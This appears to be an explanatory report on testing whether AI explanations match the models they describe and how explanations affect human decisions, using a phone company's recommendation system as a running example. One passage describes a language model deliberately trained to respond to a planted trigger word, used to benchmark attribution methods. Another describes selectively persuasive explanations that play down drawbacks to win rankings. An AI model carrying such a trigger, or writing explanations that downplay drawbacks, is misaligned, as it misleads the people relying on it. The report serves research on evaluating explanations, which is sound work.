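The version trained to decide directly missed far fewer of the moments when it should have spoken, though it interrupted wrongly slightly more often than the two versions that reasoned. It scored 0.62 on Mendi and Bent's main measure, which gives speaking and staying silent equal weight, while the other three scored 0.55 or less, but it gave no reasons for its decisions. If the phone company turned on reasoning to get rationales for its agents, the recommendations might get worse, so it would need to test the actions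 again as well as the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues reached the same general conclusion for larger models when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for the user. Letting the models reason more helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with a lot of reasoning than with none, and GPT-5.2 showed no clear change. The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, and the detailed work on traces used a much smaller model. The results may not hold for newer models, so a company that wants to show traces from one would need to run its own tests.

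### Letting a solver make the decision

In the VERDICT system, a solver makes the decision instead of a language model. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies VERDICT to deciding whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical statements, and the solver uses them to decide whether the patient is eligible. It then finds the smallest set of conditions that would have to change to reverse the decision, and a language model puts the result into words.

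The paper also proposes a test that works for any system. If an explanation cites certain conditions as decisive, changing them should change the decision:

Pivotal flip rate = share of cases in which changing the cited conditions reverses the decision

The researchers applied this test to language models that judge eligibility directly, using patients the models had rejected. One program rewrote each patient's record to remove the stated obstacles, and another checked the new record for mistakes.

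| Matcher | Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4.1 | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT | GPT-4.1 | 61.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| Direct judgement, asked what would have to change | GPT-4.1 | 57.7% |
| Direct judgement | GPT-4.1 | 48.9% |
| Zero-shot matcher | GPT-4.1 | 26.6% |

Even the best matcher rejected about a third of patients after the researchers had removed every obstacle it had cited. Some of these rejections were due to flaws in the test, since a clinician who checked a sample found that only about 80 per cent of the rewritten records were valid. If that share holds for every matcher, and every faulty record led to a rejection, the best matcher accepted about 81 per cent of the patients with valid records. The reasons it gave for refusing the other fifth would still not be enough to explain those refusals.

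VERDICT's own rate is 100 per cent, but this follows mathematically from how the solver works rather than from measurement, and it applies only to the logical statements. If the language model mistranslates a criterion, the explanation will accurately describe how the system reached a wrong decision. On one benchmark, the researchers traced 10 of 363 decisions to translation errors. Missing information in the patient's record was a more common source of disagreement with the benchmark, accounting for 31 of the 59 decisions that differed.

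The separation did not reduce accuracy. VERDICT scored higher than the other matchers on both benchmarks, though its lead with GPT-4.1 was small on one of them. A clinician who compared explanations without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against the zero-shot matcher, with 3 ties, and in 11 of 16 against direct judgement, with 2 ties. These preferences are encouraging, but they are one person's view of a few dozen explanations.

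Another of the paper's experiments is relevant to any company that puts its contact rules in a prompt. The researchers gave language models explicit rules for handling missing information and checked whether the models' decisions followed them. With the rules in the prompt, 65 to 68 per cent of decisions did. When software also applied the right rule to each condition beforehand, still only 71 to 81 per cent did. Rules about phoning customers are simpler, so a model might follow them more often, but ordinary code follows them every time and can report which one it applied.

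The phone company could use the same structure. A solver would apply conditions such as "no calls during a pause the customer requested" and "call only if the uplift is above two points", and could report exactly which of them ruled out a call. But it would take the estimated uplift of four points as an input and could not explain why the model produced that number. The agent's screen could therefore show only "our estimate is four points", without a reason for the estimate.

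## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

VERDICT's flip rate and the masking test on grocery data both change the facts that an explanation cites, run a model again and measure the difference. Many metrics are variations on this procedure. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a recent review that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. The same explanation can pass one metric and fail another, so the phone company has to decide what to check before it can test its rationales.

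### Three formulas and two small models

Two of the best-known metrics come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language software. They apply to an explanation that cites a few parts of the input. If s is the model's score and x is the customer's full record:

Sufficiency gap = s(x) − s(cited facts only)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except the cited facts)

A small sufficiency gap means that the cited facts are enough to produce the score. High comprehensiveness means that the score depends on them.

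Infidelity tests a list of attributions by treating it as a forecast:

Infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is the amount by which the tester changes each input, and φ · I multiplies each feature's attribution by its change and adds the results. The part in square brackets is the actual fall in the score. An infidelity of 0 means the attributions predicted the result of every change in the test.

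Suppose a customer has recently complained and his contract is about to end. One churn model gives a score of 0.9 to customers with either of these risk factors, while another gives it only to customers with both. Each model gives everyone else 0.1. The rationale for his score cites only the complaint.

| | Either fact is enough | Both facts are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both facts | 0.9 | 0.9 |
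| Score with the complaint only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score with the contract date only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Sufficiency gap** | **0 (perfect)** | **0.8 (worst)** |
| **Comprehensiveness** | **0 (worst)** | **0.8 (perfect)** |

Both metrics are correct. In the "either" model, the complaint is enough to produce the high score, but removing it doesn't change the score because the contract is still about to end. In the "both" model, removing the complaint lowers the score, but the complaint alone is not enough to produce a high one.

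Citing both facts would get a perfect result on both metrics in either model. So would citing the customer's entire file, so explanations can be compared fairly only if they cite the same amount. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore removes the same number of words for each method. It also counts how often the model's prediction changes instead of measuring the gap in scores. Counting these changes suits a next-best-action system, where a change in the score matters only if it changes the recommended action.

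Infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. Each fact has a Shapley value of 0.4 in both models, because the two facts share the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 equally. If the tester removes one fact at a time, the score falls by 0 in the "either" model and by 0.8 in the "both" model. The forecast fall of 0.4 is wrong by 0.4 in each case, so the infidelity is 0.4², or 0.16, for both models. If the tester always removes the two facts together, the forecast fall of 0.8 is right and the infidelity is 0. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced the metric, shows that many existing methods minimise infidelity for different sets of changes, so the tester's choice of changes may determine which method scores best.

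The example also shows why attributions that add up to the prediction prove little about whether an explanation matches the model. The values 0.4 and 0.4 add up correctly for two models that combine the facts in opposite ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists adding up as one of several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, and notes that methods designed to add up pass this test trivially.

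### A faithfulness test as three choices

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) offers an account of why these metrics conflict. It describes a faithfulness test as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts as agreement with the explanation, and how to combine the results into one number. The paper rewrites eight published metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

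The explanation "Recommended because he complained" could mean that the complaint was enough to produce the recommendation or that it was necessary for it. The sufficiency gap tests the first meaning by comparing the customer's score with the score the model gives when it has only the cited facts. The explanation counts as matching the model if the score stays high. Comprehensiveness tests the second meaning by removing the cited facts and keeping all the others, and here a fall in the score counts as a match.

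These two metrics use a single comparison for each explanation, while infidelity averages over many. A good average can hide a few large errors, and a company that promises customers a result would care more about the worst case than the average.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that each pair of metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. They compare three attributions, each with a different top two features:

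| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution wins on one metric. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics share a general requirement that an explanation make an accurate claim about the model. Which claim it should make has to depend on how people will use the explanation. For example, an agent who wonders whether fixing the complaint would make the call unnecessary needs to know whether the complaint was necessary for the recommendation, while a manager who wants to know whether other customers who complain will also get calls needs to know whether it was sufficient.

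Their account does not determine which metric the phone company should use. Even in their own case study, on notices that explain credit denials, they found competing arguments about how to treat factors that act together. The two churn models present the same difficulty.

The agreement they find between metrics also partly reflects how they defined the framework, since it covers only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the process that produced the output, so a literal reader could object that none of these tests examines that process.

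### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

To calculate any of these metrics, the tester has to remove facts from a record, but most models for tables need a value in every column, so the tester must substitute something for each fact removed. Replacing the days left on a contract with 0 describes a customer whose contract ends today. Typical values are safer, but they can create combinations that no real customer has, a problem that also affects LIME and SHAP. If the score then falls, the tester can't tell whether the cause was the missing fact or the unrealistic record.

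*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a solution called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the features of every record using the explanation method.
2. Remove the highest-ranked features, for example the top 30 per cent, from both the training and the test records.
3. Train a new model on the altered records, and repeat the training five times to reduce the effect of chance.
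4. Measure the new model's accuracy. The further it falls, the better the explanation method scores.

The new model has trained on records with missing features, so such records no longer fall outside its training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the test to small photographs. For three methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. The pixels those methods ranked highest were evidently not essential for recognising the pictures.

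That does not show that the original model ignored those pixels, because a new model can learn to use whatever remains. Suppose again that the phone company's churn model relies only on data use, which falls when calls fall. An explanation that cites data use is faithful. But if the company deletes that column and retrains, the new model will use calls instead and be just as accurate, so the explanation fails the test. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the test as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. The test is therefore a poor way to check an explanation of why one particular churn model gave this customer a high score.

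### Random explanations as a baseline

Removing almost any information can lower a model's accuracy, so a tester needs to know how much accuracy would fall if randomly chosen features were removed. The language models that cited features of grocery purchases chose no better than random on one of the three datasets. Without that comparison, they might have seemed to do well on all three.

The random choice also has to resemble the explanation in form. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on photographs of birds with two kinds of random deletion. The retrained model was 71 per cent accurate when they deleted half of each picture as scattered pixels, but only 28 per cent accurate when they deleted half as a single rectangle. By ROAR's standard, the random rectangle is a much better explanation than the random pixels, though neither depends on the model.

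Song and colleagues then blurred the attributions from real methods, which made the deleted areas more like blocks. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce ROAR's problems.

A customer's record has no neighbouring pixels, so this bias would not appear in the same form, but a similar one could. Removing three unrelated facts cited in a rationale takes away more information than removing purchases over the past 30, 60 and 90 days, because those periods overlap. A fair baseline would remove the same number of randomly chosen features, with about as much overlap as the cited ones.

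### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing a neural network's learned weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and comparing the explanations before and after. For example, if a model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an explanation based on slopes consists of the weights w₁ and w₂, so it changes when they do. A related test trains a new model on the same data with the outcomes shuffled.

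The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes work that found that some methods for images, such as guided backpropagation, produce explanations that do not depend on the model's weights. These methods had done well on other metrics and their pictures looked convincing, but they could not help a developer understand the model.

Later studies make a failed check harder to interpret. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results depend on how the tester randomises the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that they also depend on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the answer, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check.

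The phone company could run a version of this test with little effort by replacing the churn model in a test copy of its system with one trained on shuffled outcomes, then comparing the rationales given for the same customers before and after the change. A language model that writes from the customer's file alone would fail, because its sentence about billing problems would be the same whichever churn model was running. Passing would prove much less than failing, because a rationale can change with the model and still describe it wrongly.

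### Tests with a known answer

Testers can also build a model whose workings they already know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks that each follow one simple rule, such as "all of these inputs are true". They also trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. A perfect explanation of that response would put all its weight on the trigger word.

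| Method | Error on the "all true" rule (0 is perfect) | Score for finding the trigger word (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.010 | 0.669 |
| LIME | about 0.06 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.355 | 0.135 |

Integrated Gradients was perfect on the logical rule but the worst at finding the trigger word. Removing one word at a time found the trigger perfectly. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same values in different ways, so the large difference between their results probably comes from the estimation. If a company reports only that it uses "SHAP", readers can't tell which estimation method it chose, and that choice could change the reasons its agents see.

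These trigger scores are for a version of the language model that responded to the trigger very reliably. On a less reliable version, no method scored above 0.08. Part of that drop may be due to the model rather than the methods, since a planted rule provides a clear right answer only if the model follows it.

Lee and colleagues also found a fault in widely used software that reading the explanations would have been less likely to reveal. One of their models had inputs that could not affect its answer, yet the standard version of a method called DeepLIFT gave them large attributions. The software was applying a correction to the wrong output, and fixing this reduced the error from 62.9 to 0.

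In a 2026 benchmark, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on tables, images and time series. For tables, they trained a network on a known formula with three inputs. They defined each input's true importance as the change in the network's output when that input fell by a hundredth of its range. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, simple slopes scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

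The success of slopes is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark defines the truth as something that is almost a slope. Shapley values measure something different, so they could be accurate and still score badly. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, the benchmark tests one particular claim.

On images, no method scored above 0.38 for similarity. The slopes were among the best on that measure. A second measure was how well a method separates relevant pixels from random ones, and on it the slopes scored 0.50, the same as guessing. LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest score on the second measure, 0.93.

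### Testing the metrics themselves

The metrics can be unreliable even when the tester has chosen the right claim. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested metrics for image explanations using methods psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They found that the metrics could be statistically unreliable, and that small differences in how researchers calculated them significantly changed the scores.

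Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four fidelity metrics on explanations that should have scored perfectly, in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They trained decision trees on simple pictures of circles, squares and crosses, and took the explanation for each picture directly from the branches the tree followed. None of the metrics gave a perfect score, and the best was 30 per cent away from one. They concluded that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

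That conclusion may be too strong. The tree's branches show which pixels it used, but each pixel's importance was based on how useful the split had been in training. This number need not equal the change in the output when the pixel changes, which is what infidelity tests. Some of the 30 per cent could therefore reflect the difference between these two quantities. Even so, a company should not present a single faithfulness score as a measurement like weight or temperature.

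### An audit for a next-best-action system

The following audit combines tests from published studies. Those studies examined the parts separately, mostly on images and text, and did not try the whole sequence on a next-best-action system.

To start the audit, the tester draws a random sample of logged recommendations and states exactly the claim in each rationale. The tester then decides what to change based on that claim.

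| Claim | What to change | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint raised his predicted risk | The complaint | The risk score falls |
| Without the complaint, we would not have recommended a call | The complaint | The recommended action changes |
| The complaint was enough for a call | Everything else | The system still recommends a call |
| The discount lost because of its cost | The cost of the discount | The discount ranks first once it is cheap enough |

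Rerunning the software cannot test a claim about the effect of the call, which still needs a trial.

The audit should count rationales that are too vague to test separately. Otherwise a company could improve its results by making its rationales vaguer. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations by using them to predict a model's behaviour in new situations, much as simulatability gain does, and acknowledges that explanations with a few simple claims may be easier to test. Readers' impressions can't replace such testing. In the paper, one system's answers to "why" questions scored 0.99 for fluency but 0.08 for faithfulness.

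Next, the tester replays each decision from the decision record, with the same inputs, model versions, budget and random draw. The replay should produce the same action and scores. If it doesn't, the tester cannot attribute a later difference to the changed fact, so they count the case as a failure of the records and stop testing it.

The tester then changes the cited facts. Replacement values should come from real customers who are otherwise similar, to reduce the number of impossible records. Facts that move together, such as a complaint and the support calls about it, should change together. As a baseline, the tester also changes the same number of randomly chosen uncited facts. If those changes alter the recommendation about as often, the rationale has not identified anything important.

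Each run has to include the whole system: the contact rules, every action's prediction and the arbitration step. Suppose the phone company audits 200 rationales that make the second claim in the table. In 186 cases, removing the complaint changes the recommendation. In the other 14, the system still recommends a call, in nine because the call still has the highest expected value and in five because a rule triggers a call to everyone in the last month of a contract. The churn score falls in all 14, so testing the churn model alone would miss these failures.

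The company should also test the rationales in a copy of the system where it has planted the reason for a recommendation. It could add a rule that recommends a discount to every customer whose account number ends in 7, or lower the business lever on calls until the discount wins. The rationale should then name the rule or the lever. If it mentions the customer's bills instead, the program that writes the rationales does not have access to the stage that made the choice. The company could also add a column of random numbers that no part of the system uses, since any rationale that cites it must be wrong. Planted rules are simpler than most of what a model learns, so failing these tests is more informative than passing them.

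Finally, the company reports the failure rate with a confidence interval. Fourteen failures in 200 cases is 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 11 per cent. Even if the audit had found no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

The company should also report the failure rate for each action separately, because a low overall rate can hide a serious problem with one of them. If 20 of the 200 recommendations were for discounts and three of those rationales failed, the failure rate for discounts would be 15 per cent, but the interval would run from about 5 to 36 per cent. The company would need to test more discount cases before telling its agents how far to trust those reasons.

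## What explanations do to the people who read them

A rationale that passes the phone company's audit may still lead the agent to a worse decision, because she could misread it or find it so convincing that she stops thinking about the customer. Only experiments with people can show how it affects her decisions.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Acceptance means the agent follows the recommendation. Stated trust is what she says about the system when asked. Understanding means she knows how the system behaves and can, for example, predict what it would recommend if the contract had another year to run. Decision quality is whether the action she takes is better than the one she would have taken without the rationale.

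Studies often measure one of these effects and draw conclusions about another. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies. It notes that most work in the field measures understanding, trust and performance, and that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure such properties.

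One of the four outcomes can improve while another gets worse. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) found that clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning rated its advice as more useful but followed it less. The most familiar group chose the recommended drug 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the least familiar. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), counterfactual explanations improved people's decisions about loans even though participants found them harder to understand.

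### Calculating appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it takes two rates:

Correct acceptance = right recommendations followed ÷ all right recommendations

Correct rejection = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, provide the figures for both. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose drug doses for six patients with sepsis, saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system, and said whether they would stop the system from giving those doses automatically. The doctors stopped 29 per cent of the 152 safe recommendations and 83 per cent of the 76 unsafe ones.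 Correct acceptance was therefore 71 per cent and correct rejection 83 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe advice, but that includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion.)

Combining the two rates into one score can be misleading. These doctors made the right choice in about 75 per cent of cases. If only one recommendation in 20 had been unsafe, the same rates would have given them a score of about 72 per cent, while a doctor who accepted every recommendation, including every dangerous dose, would have scored 95 per cent.

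To find out what a rationale adds, a researcher has to compare both rates with and without it. Suppose the phone company gets these results:

| | No rationale | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Agents follow right recommendations | 70% | 85% |
| Agents follow wrong recommendations | 40% | 55% |
| Correct responses if 80% of recommendations are right | 68% | 77% |
| Correct responses if 50% of recommendations are right | 65% | 65% |

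The rationale makes agents 15 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, good or bad. It doesn't help them tell good recommendations from bad ones, but it improves their results when the system is usually right. A study that reports only overall accuracy would make this look like better judgement, even though the company could have raised accuracy further by having agents follow every recommendation.

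A study that contains no wrong advice can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only correct advice, which it acknowledges as a limitation, so an explanation that persuaded everyone to accept all the advice would have scored perfectly.

### Experiments on recommended treatments

Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without a recommendation and 12 with one. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1), and a clinician's score for each case was the rating of the drug they chose. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and included one wrong recommendation for every two right ones.

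Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.356 with it. The recommendations alone would have scored 0.667. The next table shows the scores with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| "Based on patients' diagnosis codes", in effect | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
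| Rules of thumb from expert prescribers | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when they received wrong advice with a list of features, the format most like a typical next-best-action rationale. They scored significantly lower than they did without advice, but not significantly lower than they did with wrong advice and no explanation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice than that they made it more harmful. The clinicians also did not sense that anything was wrong, since their confidence was about the same with wrong advice as with none.

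The study labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, which may have made the advice harder to use because clinicians could not learn how reliable any one system was. A retention agent who sees the same system every day could learn how far to trust it.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied recommendations from the sepsis system that Komorowski and colleagues had trained on hospital records. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, the doctor saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, the system's doses, or the system's doses with a list of the most important features.

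The system's advice changed fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the list of features and 85 with it. Vasopressor doses changed by the same amount either way. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the advice, which is a good reason not to evaluate explanations with a satisfaction survey. Some doctors commented that the listed features made little physiological sense.

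These results are only about acceptance. Nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis, so the experiment can't show whether the doctors' decisions got better or worse. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the advice alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion.

In the simulated ward, the screen showed doctors four kinds of explanation, including the most important features and a comparison with alternative doses. The nineteen doctors with working eye-tracking glasses looked at unsafe recommendations 37 per cent more often than safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart. They seem to have judged the dose against what they already knew. That worked well for the extreme doses in this study, but they might have missed a subtler mistake.

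Festor and colleagues also measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

Influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who planned 100 millilitres, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 has an influence score of 0.25, because the dose moved a quarter of the way towards the recommendation. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Some doctors may therefore have moved their own dose towards a dangerous recommendation even though they refused to let the system give it.

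### Evidence from other decisions

Many earlier studies found that people did better with an explained recommendation than on their own. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone did better than people using its recommendations. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent and the two together 75 per cent. People would have done best by always accepting the AI's answer, so the study could not show whether explanations improved their judgement.

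Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. When LIME was used to highlight the words behind the answer, people reached 88 per cent, which was not significantly different from 89.

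On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the phone company's table. The average hides these opposite effects. On the book reviews, explanations helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes. Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to whether explanations helped. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those shown one set of hand-picked highlights found the AI useful, compared with 57 per cent of those shown only its confidence, but the first group's decisions were no better.

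An explanation may not help its readers even when it exposes a fault in the model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure to diagnose. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 without. The headline result was a 4.4 per cent increase in diagnostic accuracy, but some of the models were deliberately biased, and these made clinicians much less accurate. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians' accuracy did not recover even when the explanations plainly showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density.

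These experiments tested older systems, and several used simple highlights or lists of features, but more recent reviews do not show that the problem has gone away. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies at low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with an explanation as well. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further gain from the explanation was not.

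*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

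In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeated the analysis using AI agents that find new studies, extract the results and update the estimate with minimal human involvement. Its estimate is −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The two intervals overlap, so this is not good evidence that teams have become worse, but newer studies have not reversed the finding. Neither average isolates the effect of explanations. People may also have done better with advice than they would have alone but still worse than the AI, so a negative value does not mean that the advice harmed them.

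### Newer kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano's loan study is more encouraging. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI prediction alone, or with a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, which lists of features did not, and also reduced mental effort when the AI was right. Counterfactuals may give people something more specific to compare with the application. But much of the benefit came from people agreeing more with correct predictions, and eight decisions per person is too few to show how people would behave after months of use.

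Explanations can also let readers ask questions. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard. Both explained the same decision tree for heart disease and offered the same SHAP values, counterfactuals and "what if" tests. In the chat version, a language model selected which tool to run, and fixed templates displayed the result. The model never received the result, so it could not misreport it.

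Ten people with healthcare backgrounds took part, but the researchers excluded five because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or other bad faith. The remaining five rated the chat assistant higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, typically by two points out of five. They rated trust the same for both. When asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead named the most important feature for patients in general, because the general and individual charts sat side by side.

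One participant, however, said that the model predicting heart disease was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which was actually the language model running the chat. Someone who confuses the two can't sensibly judge how far to trust the prediction, however clear the conversation seems. The study is far too small to establish which interface is better, and its participants made no medical decisions. Equal trust ratings also don't mean that people would act the same way. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24 per cent of the variation in reliance.

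### What a rise in clicks measures

The phone company can rarely calculate appropriate reliance, because nobody knows whether a call was the right action for a particular customer. It could instead show rationales to a random half of its agents and compare how much the two groups' customers are worth afterwards. Suppose the rationale raises the share of recommended calls that agents make from 70 to 85 per cent, and each extra call gains $8. The average gain is $1.20 per customer. Most customers are worth $400 and the rest nothing, so their values vary far more than that, and the company would need about 280,000 customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain.

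*Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-week test at SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, in July and August 2025. Customers who saw a recommendation with a rationale clicked 1.48 times as often as those who saw items chosen by staff without a rationale, and 1.61 times as often as those who saw items chosen by a conventional machine-learning system, also without a rationale.

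The test changed both the items and the text that customers saw, because the new recommendations came from a language model trained to write a reason and then name an item.

| | Rationale shown | Rationale hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New recommender | Tested | Not tested |
| Earlier methods | Not tested | Tested |

Better items could account for the whole increase. In a separate test on Amazon purchases of office products, the new recommender's first choice matched the customer's purchase in 5.14 per cent of cases, compared with 3.15 per cent for the best conventional recommender. This 63 per cent improvement did not depend on anyone reading an explanation. Park and colleagues also found that the model chose better items when it wrote a reason first, so reasons might be worth generating even if the company never displayed them.

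SK Telecom could have isolated the effect of the rationales by letting the new recommender write them as usual and hiding them from a random half of customers. The difference in clicks would then be due to the text. The published account also omits the sample size, the margin of error and the names of the products.

A click shows that the customer was interested enough to look, but not that she bought the item, was glad she did, or learned the real reason for the recommendation. The model learned from reasons that GPT-4o had written after seeing which item each shopper went on to buy. ChatGPT then graded the results on how good the text seemed and gave about 76 per cent of them top marks, but nobody tested whether changing the facts in a rationale would change the recommended item.

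### When the seller writes the reason

A company that earns money from accepted offers has a motive to write persuasive rationales, and it can do so without lying. For example, "This plan would save you $60 a year" may be accurate, and may even be the reason the system chose the plan, even if the screen doesn't mention the two-year contract that comes with it.

*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which several shops each proposed a product and an explanation, and a language model ranked the proposals for a shopper. A third of the proposals used confident, selectively positive language that played down drawbacks without inventing facts about the product. These proposals took 73 to 78 per cent of the top places.

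When the ranking model also had data on whether each shop's past claims had matched the shopper's reviews, that share fell to between 36 and 41 per cent, and shoppers more often bought the item that suited them. All the participants, including the shoppers, were language models, so the percentages may not apply to people. But Hong and colleagues cite user studies by Rahman and colleagues (2026), in which persuasive wording led real people to choose worse options more often.

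Explanations can also become persuasive without anyone intending it. LinkedIn's system learns from clicks which kind of alert to show. If a company used clicks to choose between versions of a rationale, it would keep the version that got the most clicks, whether or not that version helped readers reject bad recommendations. The company could instead judge each version by later outcomes, such as how many customers cancel the plan or complain about it. This would penalise a rationale that hid the two-year contract, but only after some customers had signed the contract.

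### Designs against over-reliance

Asking for the agent's decision first can keep her thinking. The screen would show her the customer's file and ask whether she would call, offer a discount or do nothing. It would reveal the recommendation only after she answered. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues tested several in 2021 on a task that involved making meals healthier. They found that these steps reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but that people disliked the designs that worked best.

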